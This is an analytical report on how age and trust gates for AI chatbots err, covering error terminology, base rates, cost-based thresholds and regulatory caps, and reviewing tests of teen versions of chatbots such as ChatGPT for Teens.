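# Measuring the Costs of False Positives and False Negatives in Age and Trust Gates for AI Services

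## What age and trust gates decide, and how their errors are counted

An age gate decides whether a user gets the adult or the under-18 version of an online service. A trust gate checks a person's identity, affiliation or purpose to decide whether they get a tier of the service with relaxed safeguards. AI companies use both because the same answer can suit one user and harm another. A chatbot may play out a violent story with an adult but decline it with a fourteen-year-old. It may explain a software flaw to the engineer who has to repair it, but the same explanation would help someone who wants to break in. The company seldom knows for certain who is typing, so it relies on evidence that is sometimes wrong. Wrongly restricting access harms different people than wrongly granting it.

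ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has an age gate that works in the background. Software predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they bring up, the hours of use and how long the account has existed. If a new prediction suggests that the user may be under 18, the account can move to a version named ChatGPT for Teens, even if it previously had the adult version, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The account stays open, with extra limits on graphic and sexual content. A 35-year-old whose account is moved by mistake gets an email and can restore the adult version by sending a live selfie or a photo of an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

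A trust gate works more like an application. Suppose a security researcher asks a model to analyse a weakness in some software, and the model refuses because an attacker could use the analysis. She can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme by verifying her identity online, or her employer can ask an OpenAI representative for access for its team (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In April 2026 the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on such work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the programme aims to reduce friction for defenders while preventing data theft, malware and destructive testing, so the company is considering both kinds of error.

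The age gate applies to ChatGPT users automatically, and they may learn of it only from the email, whereas a researcher at a trust gate starts in the restricted tier and has to ask for access. Age-gate errors are also easier to find afterwards, because the decision can be checked against the user's birth date. No record can confirm what an applicant to a trust gate intends, so one who misuses a model without being noticed may still be counted as a correct approval.

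*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of chatbots and children under 13, uses "age gating" more broadly, for any action that restricts access to an online service by age, which would include shutting children out altogether. The gates discussed here sort people between two versions of a service.

### Verification, estimation and inference

Age assurance means any way of establishing a person's age. Age verification takes the age from documents or official records, such as a passport. Age estimation uses a physical trait, usually the face. A model trained on portraits gives the most likely age of the person in a selfie. Age inference uses behaviour or account data, such as the records tied to an email address or what someone talks about with a chatbot. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the international standard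 ISO/IEC 27566-1 distinguishes the same three methods. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) adds parental control and consent as a further approach.

The lines between age estimation, inference and verification are not firm. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age assurance terms*, the glossary of an Australian test programme, puts behavioural features under estimation and keeps inference for verified information that implies an age indirectly. The trial's volume on estimation, Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, lists voice and movement patterns as well as the face. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), New York's final rules of July 2026 on social media feeds also allow estimation from behaviour, while inference can use a person's existing activity on the platform. OpenAI calls its system "age prediction".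 Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classes it as inference, which is correct under the definitions above because the software works from how people use their accounts. OpenAI's "verification" step is mixed, since a selfie on its own yields an estimate and only the identity document verifies age in the strict sense.

Age-checking methods fail in different ways. A driver's licence gives the exact birth date, but about 9% of US adults do not have a valid one, according to *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a 2026 post on Eric Rescorla's blog, Educated Guesswork. Face estimation errs mostly near the age limit, so a nineteen-year-old is far more likely than a fifty-year-old to be taken for a minor. Inference gives no result when the record it relies on is too thin, as Rescorla and Cooper (2025) told New York's Attorney General in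 *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, on behalf of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre. Inference can also give the wrong answer. Someone with a full New Zealand driving licence is probably an adult, but Digital.govt.nz's *Age assurance* warns that a person under 18 can hold one after an approved advanced course.

### False accepts and false rejects

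A gate makes one of two decisions about a person who belongs to one of two groups, so there are four possible outcomes.

| True status | Gate accepts (adult version, or relaxed tier) | Gate rejects (under-18 version, or refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, or honest applicant | Correct accept | False reject |
| Minor, or malicious applicant | False accept | Correct reject |

A gate makes a false accept when it lets in someone it should keep out, and a false reject when it keeps out someone it should let in. For an age gate, the false accept rate is the share of minors checked who are accepted, and the false reject rate is the share of adults checked who are rejected. A useless gate can bring the false reject rate to zero by accepting everybody, or the false accept rate to zero by rejecting everybody. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a broken pregnancy test that always reads "pregnant"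 and so never misses a pregnancy. A company that publishes only one of these rates therefore tells its users very little.

The error rates also depend on how often the gate runs. ChatGPT's age predictions can change over time, so an adult classified correctly in March may get the teen version in June. A false reject rate per check then understates the share of adults who are wrongly rejected at least once.

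Many sources use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead. In medicine, a positive result means the test found what it was looking for, but an age check can look for either minors or adults. When New York's Attorney General proposed rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, the proposal treated adulthood as the positive result, so a "false positive" was a minor taken for an adult. Rescorla and Cooper called this confusing and asked for "false accept" and "false reject". Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* still uses the older terms for the final rules, giving the limits as false positive rates among minors, and PPC Land's *Age assurance* does the same in its account of Meta's 2026 settlement with US states.

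Writing on chatbots often treats minors as the positive class instead, because the software looks for signs of youth. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges from the text of a conversation whether the speaker is under 18, and its "adult false positives" are adults taken for minors. But *AI needs more than Age Inference to protect kids* (2026), a critique of chatbot makers by the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, uses "false positives" to mean minors who pass as adults, and recommends stricter pass marks to reduce them. The Australian glossary defines "false positive" and "false negative" without specifying which group is positive.

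The two usages can give very different counts. Suppose a company announces a false positive rate of 5%, and 100 of its 1,000 accounts belong to minors. On New York's usage, 5 minors got the adult version. On the usage of Zhang and colleagues, 45 adults got the teen version. This report therefore uses "accept" and "reject", and converts figures from sources that use "positive" and "negative".

### Answers, correct answers and no answer

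A check can also end without a usable result because the photo is too dark, the email address has no history, or the user has no document to show. Rescorla and Cooper point out that this makes "success" ambiguous, since a system can succeed in returning an answer even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 100 adults each send a selfie. The software estimates an age for 96 of them but puts 30 of those 96 below the pass mark. The operator can claim a success rate of 96%, although only 66 adults got through.

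An inconclusive result is neither a false accept nor a false reject until the service acts on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident of someone's age or has incomplete information. The Australian glossary calls this design "fail safe". An adult the service has too little information about becomes a false reject. New York's final rules can have the opposite effect. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* explains that the rules allow an operator to presume a user is an adult if every method on offer is inconclusive and the operator has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor. Any minor in that group becomes a false accept. The text-based system of Zhang and colleagues also classifies cases with insufficient evidence as "not a minor". They add that this does not verify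 adulthood, and that a working service could ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy.

A service can also check a user's age with another method. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* describes a sequence that begins with inference from behaviour, moves to a biometric estimate if the result is uncertain, and keeps verification as the fallback. If an estimate is wrong because the photo was dark, the user can try the same method again in better light. A 22-year-old woman who looks 16 will probably get the same wrong estimate again, so she needs a different method. Educated Guesswork describes the first kind of error as random and the second as deterministic.

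Some results are hard to classify. Many systems set a challenge age, which is a minimum estimated age above the legal limit, such as 21 for a limit of 18. A 19-year-old man whose age is estimated from his face as 20 fails that check, even though the estimate puts him over the legal limit. Rescorla and Cooper found New York's proposal unclear on whether this result counted as a rejection or as inconclusive. They argued for inconclusive, together with a cap on the share of users for whom all of an operator's methods fail, so that operators would have a reason to offer him another method. Educated Guesswork counts people without documents as false rejects because the service turned away people it should have admitted, although one can object that the ID check never misjudged them, since they could not begin it (a "failure to enroll"). Counting them as false rejects seems right once the service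 has turned them away. If it offers another check and they pass, they were delayed but not falsely rejected.

How a company counts inconclusive results can substantially change its headline error rate. New York's limits on false accepts exclude refusals and inconclusive outcomes, according to the wording quoted by Biometric Update. Suppose a service checks 200 seventeen-year-olds, of whom 50 send unusable photos and 15 of the other 150 pass as adults. The false accept rate among those who got a result is 10%. But if the service treats the 50 with unusable photos as adults, 65 of the 200, or about a third, get the adult version. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says certification reports under the New York rules must document false accepts, false rejects and inconclusive outcomes, which gives the Attorney General most of the data needed for this calculation.

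### Base rates

A provider cannot work out what share of the people it rejects are adults from the gate's two error rates alone, even if those rates are accurate. It also needs the base rate, which is the share of minors among the people checked. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, a gate that misses 10% of the minors and wrongly rejects 5% of the adults will reject 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it rejects are adults.

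| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (flagged as under 18) | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Accepted | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The gate flags 135 accounts and 45 of them belong to adults. A third of the flagged users are adults, although the gate misjudged only 5% of adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a small slice of them is large beside the minors whom the gate catches. With a for the false accept rate, r for the false reject rate and b for the base rate, the general formula is a case of Bayes's theorem:

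adult share of flagged users = r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the same gate would flag 18 minors and 49 adults, so 73% of the flagged users would be adults. With 300 minors, that share would fall to 11%. The same gate can therefore flag mostly adults on a service for office work and mostly minors on one popular with teenagers. A high share of adults among the flagged does not by itself make a gate bad, since ten missed minors may matter more than 45 adults annoyed at being flagged.

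Overall accuracy hides most of this. The gate in the table is right about 94.5% of accounts, but a gate that accepted everyone would be right about 90% and would protect nobody. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a study for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, recommends that testers of yes-or-no checks report three measures together: the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive answers that are correct. The recommendation is sound, but the positive predictive value again depends on which answer is called positive. In the table it is 67% if "positive" means a minor and 99% if it means an adult.

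Published test results need the same conversion before anyone applies them to a live service. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues, half of them with minors as speakers. It caught about 90% of the minors, and about 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors, which implies a false reject rate of roughly 6%. If one user in ten were a minor, the same error rates would make about 38% of flagged users adults, compared with 6% in the test set. The real share could be lower, because the adult dialogues in the test were deliberately made to resemble those of teenagers, or higher, because synthetic dialogues may be tidier than what people type.

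The same calculation applies to trust gates, though the base rate is probably lower. If 20 of 2,000 applicants are malicious and the gate has the error rates of the example above, it refuses 18 malicious applicants and 99 honest ones, so 85% of the people it refuses should have been given access. The provider would struggle to notice this because it does not know how many applicants are malicious, and it learns about the two it wrongly approved only if someone catches them.

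## Theory: setting a threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

An age gate that works from a selfie or from behaviour usually produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which the score becomes a decision. Moving the threshold changes both error rates, even if the model stays the same. *Age Assessment of Youth and Young Adults Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging* estimated age from knee scans and tried several thresholds on the same estimates. With a threshold of 18.73 years for male subjects, it classified 98.1% of minors and 88.0% of adults correctly, so the false accept rate was 1.9% and the false reject rate was 12%. Whether 18.73 was a good choice depends on how much worse it is to mistake a minor for an adult than the reverse.

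### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, M the cost of a false accept and A the cost of a false reject. If the provider gives the user the adult version, it makes an error with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. If it gives the teen version, the expected cost is (1 − p)A. The teen version is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)A is less than pM, which rearranges to

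p > A / (A + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any decision between two classes. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio M/A, so the provider's choice of unit for the costs doesn't matter.

| Cost ratio (M/A) | Give the teen version when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

With a cost ratio of 10, a user who is 88% likely to be an adult still gets the teen version. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The same formula works for a trust gate if p is the probability that an applicant is malicious.

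M is easy to overstate because, as Elkan warns, people often measure different costs against different baselines. A fourteen-year-old may read something upsetting in either version of a chatbot, so M should include only the additional harm from the adult version. The teen version may also withhold information that would have helped him, and that loss reduces M. If the teen version protected minors no better than the adult one, M would be zero and accepting everybody would be the best policy.

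M also depends on how old the minor is. *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment* applies decision theory to official age checks at 18, and lets the benefit of a right decision and the cost of a wrong one vary with the person's true age. Suppose that rejecting an adult has a cost of 1, accepting a 17-year-old a cost of 5, and accepting a 12-year-old a cost of 50. If a user has a 10% chance of being 17 and is otherwise an adult, accepting her has an expected cost of 0.5 and rejecting her 0.9, so she should get the adult version. If another user has a 10% chance of being 12 and is otherwise an adult, accepting him has an expected cost of 5 and rejecting him 0.9, so he should get the teen version, even though p is the same for both.

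### Calibration and base rates

The rule works only if p is calibrated. For example, about 10% of the users the software scores at 10% should be minors. Suppose the software assigns 5% to a group of 100 users, but 15 of them are minors. If a false accept costs 10 and a false reject costs 1, the gate accepts all 100, and the 15 false accepts cost 150. Giving everyone the teen version would have cost 85, because 85 adults would have been falsely rejected.

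Many models produce scores that look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Elkan says that naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, usually ranks cases in the right order but tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability and setting the threshold there. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that deep neural networks have a similar problem. The chat-based system of Zhang and colleagues returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the speaker is a minor. A provider would have to compare such scores with known ages before using them as p.

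High cost ratios make calibration harder to check. At a ratio of 100, the provider has to distinguish users with a 0.5% chance of being minors from users with a 2% chance. If it tests 1,000 people whose true probability is 1%, it should find about ten minors, but it could find four or sixteen by chance.

An estimated age has to become a probability before the formula applies. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) describes an age gate for virtual-reality headsets that works from pictures of the back of the hand. For each picture the model gives a most likely age μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the person is under 18 is

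p = Φ((18 − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two people with an estimated age of 24. If the spread is 3 years, p is 2%, and if it is 6 years, p is 16%. With a cost ratio of 10 the gate should accept the person with the smaller spread and reject the other. The larger figure is realistic for hands, since the best model in the paper was wrong by 5.8 years on average. The researchers chose their threshold by balancing the share of minors accepted against the share of adults accepted, which is not the same as weighing what the errors cost.

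A probability that was calibrated in testing can be wrong on a live service with a different share of minors. Elkan proved how to correct it. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the correction is

live odds = test odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

where b is the base rate in the test and b′ the base rate on the service. Suppose half the people in the test were minors, but only a tenth of the users are. The correction divides the odds by nine, so a score of 30% in the test becomes 4.5% on the service. With a cost ratio of 10 an uncorrected gate would reject this user and a corrected one would accept her.

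The provider can also keep the scores as they are and move the threshold. To get the effect of a 9.1% threshold, it would have to reject users who score above 47% on the test scale. That cutoff would be 83% if 2% of its users were minors, and 19% if 30% were.

Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate differs between the test and the service, so minors on the service must resemble minors in the test, and the same goes for adults. That is doubtful when age is inferred from chat. Teenagers who ask for help with algebra probably write differently from teenagers who talk to a companion character, and some may imitate adults once they know which signals the software uses. No formula corrects for these differences, so the provider needs to test on new users whose ages are known.

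### Different thresholds for different content

A service that sets a single threshold for a whole account applies the same cost ratio to everything the account can do. ChatGPT's teen version restricts several kinds of content together. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement listed graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. An adult novelist may lose a lot if the chatbot will not write a violent scene, but few adults would miss the viral challenges.

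The table below uses invented costs for three kinds of request. For homework, the restriction is that minors get hints instead of finished answers.

| Request | M | A | Threshold | User with p = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework help | 1 | 20 | 95% | Finished answers |
| Fiction that depicts self-harm | 30 | 3 | 9.1% | Story written |
| Erotica | 40 | 1 | 2.4% | Refused |

The same user, with a 6% chance of being a minor, should get the homework answers and the story but not the erotica. If the provider has to pick one setting for the account, and she makes one request of each kind, the costs add up to 71 for a false accept and 24 for a false reject. Her 6% chance is below the resulting threshold of 25%, so she gets all three, at an expected cost of 4.3. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of content cuts the expected cost by about a third, to 2.8.

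When a conversation involves self-harm, a provider needs separate thresholds for refusing to write a story and for calling someone for help. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of an under-18 user who had suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Calling the police about a 40-year-old mistaken for a teenager could harm him much more than refusing him a story. But failing to help a suicidal teenager is also far worse than writing a teenager the story, so it is not obvious whether the threshold for calling should be higher or lower than the one for refusing.

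Setting thresholds by content is difficult because the provider has to recognise the content correctly, and a conversation can drift from a history essay into graphic violence. Users may also find it hard to understand why the chatbot treats them as adults in one conversation and not in the next. Zhang and colleagues' system takes a simpler step in this direction. It decides whether a dialogue calls for age inference before it judges the speaker's age, so low-risk conversations can go ahead without anybody guessing how old the user is.

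A service that receives only a yes or no about a user's age cannot set thresholds by content, because it never receives p. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, a review of 85 publications on age checks for children, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) note that a claim such as "over 18" can serve many decisions whose errors have unequal costs, and that the record of how someone produced the claim is usually gone by the time a service receives it. They recommend starting from the decision, working out what claim it needs, and choosing the checking method last. Recent US state laws reverse this order by having app stores and operating systems send every app the same age bands. Ma and colleagues suggest that services should at least learn whether an age band rests on a verified document or on a birth date the user typed in.

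### Capping one error instead of minimising cost

Many statisticians limit how often the more serious error may occur and then make the other error as rare as possible within that limit, without assigning a cost to either. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which was developed for testing hypotheses. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, discusses it alongside minimising the total number of errors and minimising their weighted cost. New York sets this kind of limit on the share of minors who may pass an age check.

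The two approaches can give different thresholds for the same scores. In another invented example, a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its software sorts the users into five groups with calibrated probabilities.

| p | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 50 | 10 |
| 33% | 25 | 50 |
| 7.5% | 15 | 185 |
| 4% | 8 | 192 |
| 0.4% | 2 | 463 |

The provider can put the threshold between any two groups. The next table gives the errors for each choice and their total cost if a false reject costs 1 and a false accept costs 10.

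| Groups rejected | Minors accepted | Adults rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% only | 50 | 10 | 510 |
| 33% and above | 25 | 60 | 310 |
| 7.5% and above | 10 | 245 | 345 |
| 4% and above | 2 | 437 | 457 |

A provider that minimises expected cost rejects the groups at 33% and above, as the 9.1% threshold requires, and accepts a quarter of the minors. If a regulator allows at most 10% of minors to pass, the provider also has to reject the group at 7.5%. That keeps out 15 more minors and wrongly rejects 185 more adults.

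A provider can set a cap without putting numbers on harms that are hard to measure. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives this reason for using caps in medical screening, where a wrong result can cause anxiety and pain. Few providers know their base rate, the share of their users who are minors, but they do not need it to set a cap. As *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) points out, this is because the cap concerns only the share of minors who pass.

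The drawback appears when the base rate changes. Suppose the service had ten times as many adults and the same 100 minors. The threshold under the 10% cap would stay the same, and the gate would wrongly reject 2,450 adults. In the original example, rejecting the group at 7.5% was worthwhile only if one false accept was at least 12 times as bad as one false reject. With ten times as many adults, the ratio would have to be at least 123. It is hard to see why harm to a child should count ten times as much because a service has more adult users. Yet under the cost rule, with the ratio still at 10, the gate would reject only the group that scored 83%, and half of the minors would get the adult version. A parent may reasonably want the same protection for a child on every service, and a cap on false accepts comes closer to providing it.

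Even providers that test carefully can also exceed a cap without noticing. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the obvious procedure of choosing the threshold at which the observed error in a test just meets the cap. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and set a cap of 5%. The true error rate exceeded the cap in about half of the data sets, because a test sample is as likely to understate the error rate as to overstate it.

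Their remedy is to leave a margin when setting the threshold, using a sample of cases that played no part in training. By their formula, a provider needs at least 59 minors of known age in that sample to be 95% sure that the false accept rate is at most 5%, and at least 299 for a limit of 1%. With exactly 59, it has to set the threshold so that the gate rejects all of them. Any large company could collect samples of this size, but the guarantee holds only if the minors in the sample resemble the minors on the service.

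### Whether the harms fit on one scale

One can object that the calculation is a mistake because the two errors cause different kinds of harm. A thirteen-year-old drawn into sexual role play is harmed in a different way from an adult who has to send a selfie to a company she does not trust. There may be no number of inconvenienced adults whose combined harm equals the harm to one child.

Elkan notes that costs can be something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. But this does little to answer the objection, which is about whether any common unit exists.

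A provider that sets a threshold implies an exchange rate between the two errors, even if it never states one. If it gives users the teen version whenever p exceeds t, it acts as if the cost ratio were (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 20% implies a ratio of 4, and a threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49. A challenge age also implies a ratio. If a face-estimation system has a spread of 3 years and requires an estimated age of 21, someone exactly at the pass mark has a 16% chance of being a minor, which implies a ratio of about 5. The same is true of caps. The 10% cap in the table above makes sense only for a ratio between 12 and 24.

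A company that puts children's safety first still has to weigh the two errors against each other. Altman wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. If that priority were absolute, the cost ratio would be infinite and the threshold zero. Everybody would get the teen version, because software can never be certain that a user is an adult. OpenAI gives most adults the adult version, or at least intends to, so it must accept some risk to minors for the sake of adults.

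The reply shows that a gate behaves as though the harms had a ratio, but not that the ratio is right or that the people who chose the threshold believed in it. A regulator might settle on a 10% cap because it was the strictest that available products could meet. The formula also adds up harms across people. Someone who thinks that no number of small annoyances can outweigh a child's suicide rejects that step, and the algebra doesn't justify it. And if p is not calibrated, the provider does not know what ratio its threshold implies.

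People who cannot agree on a number can often still agree on which error is worse. *Error Rates for Unvalidated Medical Age Assessment Procedures* (2018) examined the medical checks that Sweden used on asylum seekers. The estimated error rates seemed higher for adults classed as children than for children classed as adults, but the paper noted that classing a child as an adult may be the larger problem because the consequences for the child are so large. If that judgement is right, the ratio is above 1 and the threshold should be below 50%.

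A rough range of cost ratios can settle many cases. Suppose one group of advisers thinks a false accept is 5 times as bad as a false reject, and another thinks it is 50 times as bad. Their thresholds are 17% and 2%. In the invented service of 1,000 users, both groups would reject the 135 users at 33% or higher and accept the 465 at 0.4%. They would disagree only about the other 400. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise cost ratio, but only a weak reason to avoid stating one at all.

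It matters who chooses the ratio between the two costs, because a company will tend to weigh the costs it bears itself, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) describes passing a minor as a legal and regulatory issue, and refusing an adult as an efficiency issue, mainly for the business that uses the system. That may be fair for a shop, where an adult whom the camera misjudges can show the cashier an ID card. But it leaves out an adult who loses a private conversation about his illness, because he, rather than the business, bears most of that loss.

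Altman acknowledged that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI resolves the conflict. He said the company had consulted experts and wanted to be transparent about its intentions. His post gives neither a threshold nor a cost ratio, so an outsider cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gave each side.

The company can best estimate p because it has the data. Deciding how many wrongly restricted adults are as bad as one exposed minor is a value judgment, and the company has no special knowledge of the answer. A legislature or regulator that answers to both groups has a better claim to set the acceptable range. The company could then choose and publish a threshold within that range for each kind of content. Ma and colleagues note that the UK Children's Code bases the certainty a service needs on the risks it creates for children, while Ofcom applies one standard to every service under its age-check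 duties. Neither gives a unit for comparing certainty with the harm from an error. Ma and colleagues propose that regulators assess the complete process, from evidence to decision. This would show what each error affects, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Defaulting to the teen version when unsure

OpenAI's policy of giving users the teen version when it is not confident of their age is incomplete without a threshold, because every prediction leaves some doubt. A user with a 5% chance of being a minor should get the teen version if the cost ratio is 100, but the adult version if it is 10.

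When the provider knows nothing about a new user, her p is the share of new users who are minors. If that share is a tenth, the teen version is the right default when one false accept is more than 9 times as bad as one false reject. If it is only a fiftieth, a false accept has to be more than 49 times as bad. A cautious default is therefore easier to defend where many users are young. Quick appeals for adults also make it easier to defend, because a shorter false reject does less harm and so lowers the threshold.

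The provider could also delay the decision and ask for a selfie or a document. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for a system that may decline to classify a case. (Chow calls this "rejecting" the case, which is different from rejecting a user.) Let W be the cost of asking, including the errors of the second check. Asking has the lowest expected cost when W is less than both pM and (1 − p)A, or equivalently when p is between W/M and 1 − W/A. With A at 1, M at 10 and W at 0.2, the provider should accept users with p below 2%, reject those with p above 80% and ask everyone in between. According to Hu's *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011), asking can be worthwhile only if W is below AM/(A + M). Here that limit is 0.91, so asking can be worthwhile unless its cost is close to that of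 a false reject.

This rule needs accurate probabilities even more than the simple threshold does, because it uses them at two points. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. W is also hard to estimate. Hu observes that the costs of errors may be known from the application, but the costs of declining to decide generally are not.

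OpenAI combines the two ideas in a different order. It applies the teen version first and lets the user decide whether to send a selfie. Adults who do not mind the limits can skip the selfie, but an adult who does not notice the change, or will not send a picture of her face, stays in the teen version.

A default can also apply to only some content. Under the invented costs for the three kinds of request, the provider should refuse the erotica and the self-harm story to a new user with a 10% chance of being a minor, but give him the finished homework answers. If the provider could only choose one version for the whole account, he would get all three, because 10% is below the 25% threshold.

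## Surveys, product tests and case reports: what each error costs the person misjudged

M, the cost of a false accept, covers only the extra harm a minor suffers from getting the adult version instead of the teen version, so it depends on how well the teen version protects minors. For example, if the teen version promises to alert a mother to her fifteen-year-old daughter's eating disorder, a girl in the adult version loses that protection only if the alerts work. A, the cost of a false reject, depends on what the teen version withholds from adults and what they must give up to leave it.

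To measure M directly, a researcher would have to ask both versions the same questions and then find out how the different answers affected real teenagers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover some of the first step and very little of the second.

### How much a teen version changes the answers

The closest measurement comes from *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In half of the conversations, the researchers also told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and instructed it to put safety first, refuse romantic role play and encourage support from trusted people. They based these instructions on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, so the instructed chatbots are a reasonable stand-in for a teen version. A second language model graded the replies against 22 criteria that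 clinicians had helped to write.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the instruction and 24.9% with it. A chatbot failed a criterion if it made a mistake in any variant of a scenario, so the failure rate for single conversations was lower. The improvement varied a lot by topic.

| Criterion | Failures without the instruction | Failures with it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
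| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% | 39 |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% | 34 |
| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% | 0 |

On these figures, a false accept could matter a good deal to a lonely boy who treats the chatbot as his girlfriend. It would make no difference to a girl who only hints at suicide, because the chatbots failed her about half the time with or without the error. Even on emotional dependence, most of the improvement was partial, and the share of fully adequate replies rose only from about 4% to about 18%.

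The choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the criteria without the instruction, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% with it. By this measure, a minor misclassified as an adult on GPT-6.1 Sol is safer than one classified correctly on Gemini 3.6 Flash. A value of M from one company's product is therefore not a reliable estimate for another's.

No real teenager took part in the study or checked the simulated messages. The grading is also less certain than the grader's 91% agreement with the majority of clinicians suggests, because most of the judgements compared were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A failed criterion means that the answer was bad, but does not necessarily mean that it harmed anyone.

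### The tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. In October, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media is a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, and its Youth AI Safety Institute ran the tests. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

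The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly from accounts registered to teenagers. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline.

| Reply to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
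| Gave any of the resources counted | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play in both periods and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. So the teen version protects minors in some respects, though it missed about a quarter of the referrals it should have made.

The testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds both times, so the table does not compare the adult version with the teen version, although Engadget calls the earlier product the "vanilla chatbot". The drop in hotline referrals means that the teen version changed over the summer, but it does not show how the adult version would have answered. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods. The institute did not calculate how far its reviewers agreed with one another.

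The missed parental alerts are the most disputed finding. OpenAI promises to notify parents of high-risk conversations if they have linked their account to their teenager's. Employees review the flagged text first, and the company told Engadget that it aims to send the alert within an hour. The testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. They received four alerts in all their other testing, each on an account with weeks of such conversations. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message is.

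OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group. The four alerts don't show which explanation is right, because an account used for weeks had both a long history and a long-standing link. The institute could separate the two explanations by linking an account, using it for a week of harmless homework questions and only then disclosing a crisis.

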